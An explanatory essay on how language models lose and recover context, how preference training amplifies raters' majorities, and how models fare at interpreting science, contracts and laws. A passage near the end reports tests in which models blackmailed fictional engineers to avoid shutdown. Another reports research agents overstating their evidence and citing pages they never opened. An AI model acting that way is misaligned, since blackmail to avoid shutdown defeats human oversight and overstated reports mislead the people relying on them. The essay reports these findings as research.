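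Part of this disagreement is about terminology. When Kommers and colleagues explain how a model represents context, they refer to statistics about which words occur together, which Durt calls co-text. Their comparison with human readers also claims more than the mechanism supports, because a model that gives two next words similar probabilities may be representing two readings of the text or only two synonyms. But both sides accept that words carry some information about the situation they came from, and researchers can measure how much.

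### Inferring an unstated situation

Let c stand for a situation that the text doesn't mention, such as the writer being sarcastic. The best possible prediction of the next word is then an average over the possible situations:

p(next | text) = Σ p(next | text, c) × p(c | text)

The sum runs over every situation c. In each term, the first factor is the probability of the next word in that situation, and the second is the probability of that situation given the text so far.

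Suppose a customer writes, "Thank you for this truly wonderful plant pot." A reader thinks the customer is equally likely to be sincere or sarcastic. The next sentence is "It switched itself off overnight." If a sarcastic customer is ten times as likely as a sincere one to write that, the odds of sarcasm rise from even to 10 to 1, a probability of 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Another cue that is three times as likely if the customer is sarcastic, given everything before it, would raise the odds to 30 to 1, or about 97 per cent.

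This changes what the reader should expect next. If 20 per cent of sarcastic customers and 1 per cent of sincere ones go on to demand a refund, the chance of a demand is 10.5 per cent when sarcasm and sincerity are equally likely. After the sentence about the pot switching itself off, it rises to about 18 per cent. Training rewards better predictions, so it also rewards a network for picking up such cues, even though nothing in the data is labelled "sarcastic".

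If sincere and sarcastic reviewers are equally likely to write "This is a very insightful paper", the likelihood ratio is 1, and the sentence alone doesn't change the odds that the reviewer was sincere. If 95 per cent of the reviewers who wrote it in the training texts were sincere, the best estimate stays at 95 per cent, and a model that therefore treats the sentence as sincere will misread every sarcastic reviewer. More training text could make that estimate more accurate, but it couldn't show which kind of reviewer wrote this sentence. A human reader who had only the sentence couldn't tell either. A colleague who saw the reviewer's face could tell from the expression, which the text doesn't record.

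The formula also implies that an ideal predictor that gives a situation a probability of zero can never raise that probability, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. A claim under a law passed last month may be such a situation, unless the model can assemble it from more familiar ones or the prompt describes it.

The formula describes an ideal predictor, which a real network can only approximate. In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues gave some reason to expect networks to do so. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a model trained on documents with hidden topics will pick up a task from examples in its prompt by inferring the topic the examples share.

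A model can therefore recover some, but not all, of what data preparation removes, depending on how much the remaining words reveal. This doesn't answer Durt, for whom predicting text as if one knew the situation is still different from being in it. But it removes one reason to think that a model's predictions can't reflect context.

### What models recover from the words

Models can infer personal details about authors from their writing. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as age, occupation and home town. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. In one of their examples, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The commuter never names the city, but the phrase is much more likely to come from someone who drives there.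 The researchers could score only details that human labellers had established, so the test left out people whose writing reveals little about them.

A model can have trouble telling when its training texts were written. In *Set the Clock* (2024), Bowen Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 2 on questions whose answers change over the years. Its training data ran into 2022, but it mostly gave answers that had been correct around 2019. A page that names a country's leader often doesn't include the date it was written, and older pages may well outnumber newer ones. Training the model to answer as of 2022 improved its accuracy considerably, so it had already learned much of the newer information without identifying it as newer.

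When a prompt leaves the situation open, a model falls back on whatever was common in training. Zaghouani describes the model as interpreting from a "horizon" made of statistics about its texts, where a person's horizon comes from experience. The evidence includes a 2024 study by Tarek Naous and colleagues, who gave models Arabic sentences to complete about food, drink and people's names. The models, even those adapted for Arabic, too often supplied Western answers. An Arabic sentence is already a strong cue to an Arab setting, so the models also gave too little weight to a cue they had, and missing context can't be the whole explanation.

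### Training with labels and training on the past

Another approach is to stop discarding the context. Soni, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *Large Human Language Models*, point out that ordinary training treats texts by millions of people as if one universal author had written them all. They propose conditioning every prediction on a description of the person, H:

Pr(text | H) = Pr(token 1 | H) × Pr(token 2 | token 1, H) × …

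In an earlier experiment, Soni and colleagues derived H from each author's previous social media posts and added it to a modified GPT-2. This lowered perplexity by up to 20 points. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The model also got better at detecting an author's stance on an issue and estimating the author's age. Durt could correctly reply that the researchers had added co-text, since H came from more text, but ordinary data preparation separates that co-text from the post.

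Web addresses are easier to add, since developers already have them. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Tianyu Gao and colleagues put the name of the website before each text for the first 90 per cent of training, then used plain text for the rest so that the model could also work without labels. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way matched the average test score of an ordinary one while using a third less data. The labels also gave users some control. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address made harmful output less likely, and an invented address, factquizmaster.com, improved answers to general-knowledge questions. No such site was in the training data, so the model had to rely on what the name suggested.

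Scrambled addresses worked about as well as real ones during training, which suggests that the addresses helped mainly by marking which texts belonged together. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), which estimated how many facts a model can store, also found that site names helped models retain facts when most of the training text was junk.

Labels can also make a model worse. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), Rei Higuchi and colleagues trained models on artificial texts with known hidden structure, some with labels and some without. Labelled training helped when the test prompt was long enough to reveal the hidden structure and hurt when it was not, probably because a model that always receives the label has less need to practise inferring it from a few words. A developer who labels every complaint with its source may therefore get a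 model that does worse on a short, unlabelled request.

Historians and economists have a different problem, because a model trained on recent text has learned from accounts of what happened after the period they are studying. They can avoid this by training only on texts from before a set date. Daniel Göttlich and colleagues did so for Ranke-4B, a family of models announced in 2025 with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. The 1913 model's training texts contain nothing about the First World War. In 2025, Songrun He and colleagues also trained a series of models with successive cut-off dates and used them to predict share prices from the news. Their results were close to those of a much larger ordinary model, so hindsight apparently gave the ordinary model little advantage on that task.

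In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), Ted Underwood, Laura Nelson and Matthew Wilkens gave a current model some old prose and asked it to continue in the same style, but the output did not match the period. Further training on period texts produced prose that fooled an automated judge but not human readers. A model can correctly recognise the period of a text and still predict its prose badly, because so little of its training data came from that period.

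Restricting the training texts to one period fixes only part of their context. A model trained only on texts from 1913 or earlier still has to infer who wrote each text and for whom, and those texts come mainly from people whose words were printed and kept.

### Findings that lose their limits

Scientific summaries are a good place to look for lost meaning, because a finding depends heavily on who took part in the study and under what conditions. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the source texts, 200 abstracts from leading journals and 100 full medical articles. They checked whether each summary dropped a quantity such as "75 per cent of patients", moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

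One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats of a certain kind than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that drinking coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which turned a result about the people studied into a general statement about coffee.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a conclusion of this broader type. When the researchers asked for a summary, such a conclusion appeared in 89 of the summaries by LLaMA 3.3 70B, 65 by ChatGPT-4o and 46 by DeepSeek, but only 31 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across different prompts, the first three models overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies generally increased overgeneralisation, and raised DeepSeek's count from 46 to 87. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals.

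The researchers also compared the models' summaries of the full articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure. These experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have drawn broad conclusions more often.

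The measure is strict enough to count "surgery is associated with a lower risk" as broader than "surgery was associated with a lower risk", although many readers would hardly notice the change of tense. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether the broader claims went beyond the text, not whether they were true.

These failures also differ from the case of the sarcastic reviewer because the prompt included the limits of each study. The model didn't need to infer them, but it left them out. Training may still have contributed, since news stories and textbooks often report findings without the details of the study. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that post-training may also play a part, because people may rate confident, widely applicable answers more highly. The large differences between models make it unlikely that learning from text inevitably causes this fault.

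Later studies changed both the task and the models. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate statements such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople thought that such statements applied more widely, and found them more credible, than most scientists did. The models gave even higher ratings than laypeople, whom the researchers had predicted would give the highest. A scientist may write such a statement with a particular group of patients in mind, and a model that treats it as a claim about nearly everyone may repeat it as one.

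Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether five models preserved a writer's degree of certainty. In one case, a radiologist had offered lung disease as a possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and the model's paraphrase stated it as the cause. Depending on the model, between 30 and 49 per cent of outputs changed the level of certainty on average, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times more likely to raise it than to lower it. Certainty changed most often, in up to 75 per cent of outputs, when models rewrote a finding as a newspaper report. Repeated paraphrasing of medical text made these changes more common. Claude 4.5 Haiku raised the certainty of 20 per cent of examples after one round and 40 per cent after five.

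Belem and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that news media inflate about 30 per cent of scientific findings, so models may have partly learned this habit from journalism. Another model judged the changes in certainty, and its judgements matched the average human judgement more closely than individual people's did. But people agreed only weakly with each other, so small shifts are uncertain.

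The two groups got different results from one possible remedy, making the model's choice of words less random. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions when they kept randomness to a minimum, but Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable token increased distortion. Their models and measures differed, so a user can't rely on low randomness to solve the problem.

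Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested newer systems that search for sources and write long reports. For each main conclusion, one program collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence against it or limits on it. A model then scored how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence, from 1 for not at all to 5. These are the percentages of conclusions with scores of at least 3, which the researchers call materially misleading, and at least 4, on the largest of their four sets of questions:

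| System | 3 or more | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5 | 3.6 |
| QUEST | 55.2 | 11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5 | 6.2 |
| DR Tulu | 61.3 | 7.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4 | 35.3 |

Claude models had been the most faithful in the 2025 study, but here the two GPT models overstated their evidence about half as often. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the change in order also suggests that these errors depend on how developers build and train each system. Singha Roy and colleagues also found that systems don't always open the pages they cite. Luna opened only 19 per cent of the pages in its references, so it may never have retrieved some of the limits it left out.

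Models do better when someone asks about the limits directly. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) describes a test with 75 questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro neither invented nor distorted anything, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano did so seven times. However, the larger models left out more of what the experts had mentioned. It therefore helps to ask whom a study covered, since a summary may not mention it.

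## How human judgements enter training

The other half of the objection is that training disregards the human judgement that interpretation needs. People make decisions at nearly every stage of development, but only part of each decision reaches the model.

| Stage | What people decide | What training uses |
|---|---|---|
| Data selection | which texts are worth learning from | the texts they kept |
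| Demonstrations | how to answer a request well | the finished answer |
| Comparisons | which of two answers is better | the choice |
| Grading rubrics | what earns points, and how many | the score |
| Written principles | how the model should behave, and sometimes why | texts and rankings based on the principles |

DCLM, for example, modelled its filter on popular explanations, which was a judgement about good writing. For a demonstration, a person writes a good answer to a request and the model learns to predict it token by token, as in pretraining. Someone demonstrating a complaint letter might leave out a threat of legal action because the customer wants to keep using the shop. The letter doesn't state this reason, so the model has to work out from other demonstrations which detail of the request explains the omission.

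A rubric for the letter about the plant pot might give four points for asking for the correct sum, £50, and two for a friendly tone. By setting these points, the rubric's writer has decided that a rude letter with the right sum is better than a friendly one with the wrong sum. A grader, often another language model, can then apply that judgement to thousands of letters.

### From votes to a reward

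Comparisons became a standard part of post-training after 2022, when Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how they had trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked the model's answers. Two contractors agreed on the better answer about 73 per cent of the time.

Suppose a customer asks for a letter about the plant pot and doesn't mention tone. The model drafts a firm letter and a friendly one, and 100 raters each pick the draft they think is better. Sixty choose the firm letter and 40 the friendly one.

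To turn such votes into something a model can learn from, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a number, called a reward, and assumes that the gap between two rewards determines how often people prefer one answer to the other. In the form that *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) uses,

P(firm beats friendly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of firm − reward of friendly))

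Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to both rewards changes nothing.

Developers then train a reward model, typically a language model modified to output a single number, to predict the raters' choices. With the same logarithmic penalty as in pretraining, a reward model that gives the firm letter a probability p of winning has an average penalty over the 100 votes of

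−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

This penalty is lowest when p is 0.6. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that, in general, minimising it brings the predicted split as close as possible to the raters' split. A 60 per cent share means odds of 1.5 to 1, so the reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The reward model still contains the raters' disagreement, because anyone could recover the 60/40 split from this gap.

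The disagreement largely disappears in the next step, when developers train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only for answers like the ones people rated. Without it, the language model may drift towards strange text that happens to get a high reward. The best trade-off gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β). For two answers, this means

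final odds = starting odds × (rater odds)^(1/β)

If the two letters were equally likely at the start and β is 0.1, the final odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The trained model writes the firm letter about 98 per cent of the time. Compared with an even split, this raises the average reward by about 0.20 and costs only about 0.06 in penalty. The table shows how often the model would write the firm letter for other splits and penalty weights:

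| Raters who prefer the firm letter | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

These figures assume an exact optimum and only two possible answers. Real training stops short of the optimum, and developers use different weights and sometimes rescale the rewards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that, with no penalty, the best policy is always to give the answer with the highest reward, however small its lead. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model but uses a rearranged version of the same formula, so the same arithmetic applies.

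A penalty weight of 1 reproduces the raters' split only if the starting model had no preference. If that model wrote the friendly letter 99 per cent of the time and 60 per cent of raters preferred the firm one, training would raise the firm letter's share only from 1 to 1.5 per cent. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this effect preference collapse and reports it in experiments with two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The paper proposes a different penalty, designed to make the trained model's answers match the raters' split.

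The amplification affects whatever the request leaves open, but a model can still adapt to what the customer tells it. If the request mentions that the customer likes the shop, raters might prefer the friendly letter by 90 to 10, and the same steps would then make the model write friendly letters for requests like that.

### Why raters disagree

Training can turn a 60 per cent majority among raters into 98 per cent of the model's answers, which is an improvement if the minority is mistaken. If 60 raters choose the letter with the correct amount, £50, and 40 choose the other because they miss an arithmetic error, the trained model becomes more reliable than the raters. But the same votes could come from 100 people who read both letters carefully and liked different ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes label noise, which includes raters' mistakes, from preference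 ambiguity, where several answers are valid for users who want different things. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that some raters may have no preference until they are asked for one, in which case their votes don't measure an existing preference.

Experts also disagree in their judgements. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), on safety tests of AI for mental health, attributes its experts' disagreements to differences in their frameworks and norms, which clearer instructions probably wouldn't resolve. The paper also cites an earlier collection of safety ratings, DICES, in which demographic factors predicted disagreement. Whom a developer hires can therefore change what the model learns, and outsiders usually can't find out who was hired. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), developers of major models virtually stopped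 reporting their annotators' backgrounds after 2022.

Sometimes no set of rewards fits the votes. Suppose there is also a very short draft, and the raters form three equal groups with these rankings:

- firm, friendly, short
- friendly, short, firm
- short, firm, friendly

Two thirds of the raters prefer the firm draft to the friendly one, two thirds prefer the friendly draft to the short one, and two thirds prefer the short draft to the firm one. To match each majority, the Bradley-Terry model needs a reward gap of ln 2, but the three gaps around the cycle must add up to zero. The model's best fit gives all three drafts the same reward, which wrongly predicts an even split on every pair. Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century, and they are a central problem in social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*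 (2026) applies that theory to preference training.

Votes also leave out the rater's reasons. One rater may choose the friendly letter because the customer might want to shop there again, and another because firm letters seem rude. If the customer had sworn never to return, the first rater would switch to the firm letter and the second would not, but their votes in the training data are identical. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) calls this a fundamental flaw in preference data, which includes both answers but not the difference that decided the choice. When its developers mixed pairs that reflected opposite preferences, their reward models tended to learn accidental features such as formatting. Specifying beforehand what each comparison was about improved language models' labels and helped avoid the problem.

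Most preference collections have too few ratings per answer to show how much people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each item, 31,250 in all. The items were based on 50 open-ended requests from real conversations with a chatbot. Raters often disagreed about which of two answers was better. The researchers compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four models acting as judges. The scores tracked human ratings less closely when people rated the answers about equally or disagreed about them.

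Part of that drop is a statistical effect, since answers with similar ratings leave little variation for any score to predict. But it still matters in practice if a reward model scores two equally good answers differently, because training will then push the language model towards one of them for no good reason.

### Similar answers from different models

If preference training turns slight preferences into near-certainties, models trained on similar preferences should give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues looked for such similarity by asking 25 models for 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests. Software converted the answers into vectors and scored how similar they were, with 1 meaning that two vectors pointed in the same direction. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models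 ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case, such as "sleek, without compromising".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers need a better comparison. Random answers to different requests have a similarity of about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In the original study's data, they found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas in response to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between these pairs, similarity exceeded 0.8 in 20 or 32 per cent of cases, depending on how they identified different ideas, compared with 61 per cent for all same-request pairs in one of the original experiments. The models do repeat themselves, but much less than the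 original comparison suggested.

The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave this request to 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so the models may have learned a human habit. To find out, researchers would need to know how often people choose the river today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

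Changing the prompt can make a model's answers somewhat more varied. Across 12 topics, asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 to about 35 per cent. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so much of the added variety may be in the wording.

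Jiang and colleagues don't claim to know why models converge. Preference training plausibly contributes. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) cites studies in which this training concentrated a model's survey answers on a few options and made co-written texts more alike. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models without post-training partly reproduce the range of opinion in their pretraining text. The formula above shows how that range could narrow. If a starting model chose the river 60 per cent of the time and raters preferred it by only 55 to 45, training with a penalty weight of 0.1 would raise its share to about 92 per cent. But training on each other's output would also make models more alike, and synthetic text is now common in training data.

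### Training for several viewpoints

Researchers who want models to reflect a range of human values call their aim pluralistic alignment. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works in and around this field and found that they pursue three different goals. For the letter about the plant pot, these would mean:

- **Overton pluralism.** The model presents the range of views that people hold, for example by offering both a firm draft and a friendly one.
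- **Steerable pluralism.** The model faithfully adopts a perspective that someone specifies, so a customer who asks for a friendly letter gets one.
- **Distributional pluralism.** The model's answers match the split in a population, so 60 per cent of its letters are firm and 40 per cent friendly.

Matching the population would suit a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but it would be a strange way to serve this customer, who would get a friendly letter 40 per cent of the time whatever he or she wanted. Steering is more useful here if the customer knows what to ask for. Wu and Bodhwani also separate these goals from the choice of whose views should count, whether a whole population's, a country's or a smaller group's.

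In 2024, Shangbin Feng and colleagues proposed training separate models to represent different communities and having another model combine their answers. Each community's weight can reflect its share of the population. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) argues that this method assumes each community's model represents it well, which is hard to test, and uses data on people's actual values instead. In *VISPA* (2026), Zheng, Zhong and colleagues avoid further training by selecting values relevant to the prompt and steering the model towards them as it writes. They report strong results for all three goals.

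A method that learns from groups with different preferences needs a rule for combining them. MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, aims for the best possible result for the worst-off group. Suppose a group of 60 people and a group of 40 prefer different letters, and each group values its preferred letter at 1 and the other at 0. Under this rule, the model should produce each letter half the time, despite the difference in group size. Someone has to decide whether that is better than following the majority.

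The preference data matters as much as the rule applied to it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes PRISM, a collection of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries, which showed that what people want from a model is subjective and depends on context. PERSONA also represents 1,500 users, but both the users and their feedback are synthetic. Inventing raters is cheaper than recruiting them, but a model trained on synthetic feedback learns another model's predictions of what people prefer.

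### Principles with reasons

Written principles can include the explanations that votes leave out. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude's old constitution, a list of standalone principles, with a long explanation of how it wants the model to behave and why. *Claude's new constitution* argues that models need to understand the reasons to use good judgement in new situations. The new constitution still has fixed rules for some especially high-stakes behaviour. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for comments. Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses, so a model makes many of the individual judgements using principles that people wrote.

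In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

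OpenAI's new Model Spec takes an approach to interpretation that is much closer to what the critics ask for than a 60/40 vote is. OpenAI warns against following instructions only literally, but also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). If a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can mention this but should leave the decision to the user. In the plant pot case, the model could point out that a firm letter might harm the customer's relationship with a shop they like, and then write whichever letter the customer chooses.

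Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

Some evidence suggests that training works better when the example responses include the reasoning behind them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up earlier tests in which models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses reduced the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 per cent when the ethical deliberation was left out, and to 3 per cent when it was included.

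Principles carry over less reliably to situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Anthropic researchers have proposed a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model trains on documents that discuss its specification and the reasons for it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested this with a charter of seven clauses. The documents covered all seven, but the later fine-tuning examples covered only five. Control models that weren't trained on the documents learned those five clauses just as well from the examples. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-air and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-weight Gemma model. The models learned something from the written principles alone, but they still broke these two clauses about half the time or more.

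Training therefore takes some account of human judgement, but developers often pool people's judgements, collect them before the situation in question arises and discard the reasons behind them. Written principles with explanations restore some reasons, but only those of the few people who wrote the document. A rater who chose the friendly letter so that the customer could go back to the shop still has no way to convey that reason in training.

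How much this matters depends partly on whether anyone can still change the result. A customer who dislikes the firm letter can ask for a friendlier one before posting it. If the shop uses a model to reject refund claims automatically, the customer may never get to explain, and the outcome depends on what raters and the people who wrote the principles decided beforehand.

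## Interpreting laws and literature

Suppose the shop refuses to pay the £50. Its guarantee covers any plant pot that fails "in normal use", and the manager replies that leaving a heater on all night isn't normal use. The customer thinks it is, because orchids need warmth most at night. No calculation can settle this, because they disagree about what "normal use" means in this guarantee.

### Readings without an answer key

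A careful reader would look at the rest of the guarantee. Suppose a later clause excludes "continuous operation", which seems to favour the shop. But according to the leaflet in the box, owners should leave the pot switched on from November to March, so the exclusion probably concerns something else, perhaps commercial greenhouses. The reader then rereads "normal use" with a different idea of what the guarantee is for. This movement between the parts and the whole is called the hermeneutic circle, and Kommers and colleagues compared attention to it. According to Razeghi, Friedrich Schleiermacher, who turned hermeneutics into a general theory of understanding, saw the circle as the way understanding develops rather than as a logical fault.

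Readers also bring their own assumptions. The philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer used the word "horizon" for what a person can see from a particular place in history. He thought inherited assumptions make understanding possible, although a text may correct them. A text has a horizon too, formed by the concerns of its time. He called the meeting of the two a "fusion of horizons", which gives the reader a view that neither contained before.

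A judge might have to decide whether a park rule from 1890 that bans "carriages" applies to electric scooters. The people who wrote the rule had no opinion about scooters for the judge to recover. But they had a reason for writing it, perhaps that fast carriages frightened children, and knowing this reason may change what the judge notices about scooters.

Two judges can read the same rule differently and both have good reasons. A language model has no answer key to train on here, as it does for sums and formal proofs. The person who loses the case can also expect the judge to explain the decision and answer for it.

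### The case for asking a model

In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman proposed that judges use language models to help interpret contracts. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein describe the proposal and argue against it in *Generative Misinterpretation* (*Harvard Journal on Legislation*, January 2026).

Judges already consult dictionaries, and they rarely explain why they chose one definition over another. A language model is trained on far more everyday language than any dictionary editor has read, and it costs very little to use. It can also process a whole contract and the documents around it. Arbel and Hoffman think this could ease an old dispute between textualists, who want judges to keep to the words so that decisions are predictable, and contextualists, who want judges to consider the surrounding evidence. They describe the method as "good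 enough for many cases", but they don't propose to replace judges with it.

Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, tried something similar in 2024. In one case, *Snell*, the question was whether an insurance policy for landscaping covered the installation of a trampoline. Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted. ChatGPT answered that it did. In another case, a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the robber's sentence depended on whether the cashier had been "physically restrained". Newsom put the question to three models ten times each. The answers varied in wording but consistently defined the phrase as requiring some tangible force. Both opinions were concurrences, which add a judge's own views to a decision without determining it.

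The lawyer Adam Unikowsky asked Claude to decide US Supreme Court cases from the lawyers' written arguments. Claude reached the same result as the Court in 27 of 37 cases.

The comparison with dictionaries is fair, since a judge who relies on a dictionary or on personal intuition is also using an imperfect instrument. A model's answer has the added advantage that anyone can check it by asking the same question, but only if the model gives the same answer each time.

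### Small changes, different answers

Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated several of these experiments with small changes. One experiment concerned the Famiglios, whose prenuptial agreement measured the length of their marriage up to the date either of them filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the petition and filed again several years later. Millions of dollars depended on which filing date counted.

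Arbel and Hoffman had asked an OpenAI model which filing determined the length of the marriage. At the crucial point in its answer, the model gave "second" a 94.72 per cent probability of being the next word and "first" 0.68 per cent. OpenAI later withdrew that model. With the replacement it recommended, "first" was more than twice as likely as "second".

The replacement's word probabilities also depended on how its sentence began. In "the … filing", "first" was twice as likely as "second" to fill the gap, but in "the date of the … filing", "second" was five times as likely as "first". These ratios therefore compare the probabilities of words in a particular sentence and are not the model's estimate of how most people would read the agreement.

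The critics then turned the question into a multiple-choice one and swapped the order of the options. This table shows how often each model chose the second filing date:

| Model | Second date listed as A | Second date listed as B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 94% | 1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100% | 90% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet mostly chose option A, whatever it was. A court that compared these two models as a safeguard would have found that they agreed, but for a reason unrelated to the contract. Claude 3 Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models, preferred the second date in both orders. This one case suggests, though weakly, that only some language models have this weakness.

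Two GPT-4 models were less sensitive to the order of the options but often did not choose one. GPT-4 Turbo chose the second date 18 per cent of the time when Mark was paying Jennie and 49 per cent when Jennie was paying Mark. GPT-4o showed a similar difference.

Answers to the trampoline question were just as unstable. Grimmelmann and colleagues put Newsom's two questions to a version of GPT-3.5 a thousand times. It answered yes 12.4 per cent of the time and no 7.8 per cent, and otherwise avoided a definite answer. When they began with "whats landscaping mean?" and asked the second question in a similar style, it answered yes 6.6 per cent of the time and no 42.4 per cent. Chance differences in its first answer also affected its second. When the list of examples in the first answer ended with "or other elements" instead of "or other features", the ratio of yes to no rose by 71 per cent.

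Some settings that affect the result are hard for a judge to see. After Hurricane Katrina, courts had to decide whether "flood" in an insurance policy included floods caused by people, such as those from a failed canal wall. Arbel and Hoffman converted the policy clause and a list of possible causes into vectors and measured how similar they were. Natural and man-made causes were mixed together in the results, which suggested that "flood" covered both.

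The original study measured the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which depends on the point from which the angle is measured. From (0, 0), the points (10, 1) and (10, −1) lie in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98. From (10, 0), they lie in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Grimmelmann and colleagues changed the reference point, the way the scores were scaled, or both. Changing the scale alone weakened the original result. Changing the reference point alone made the method fail its own quality check, which used terms unrelated to floods. With both changes, natural and man-made causes largely separated, which reversed the original finding.

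Some of these tests are more damaging than others. Survey designers know that people also respond to the wording of a question, and someone who writes "whats" may want a looser answer. But swapping options A and B, or the spouses' names, doesn't change the contract, so it shouldn't change the answer.

The models in these tests are also old, so the percentages don't describe current ones. Later studies have reached similar conclusions, though none tested the newest models. In 2025, Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues found that changing the format of a question could reverse a model's interpretation of a legal term, and that models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. Brandon Waldon and colleagues warn that a lawyer could exploit this sensitivity to get the answer they want from a procedure that looks neutral.

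### Whether a steady answer measures meaning

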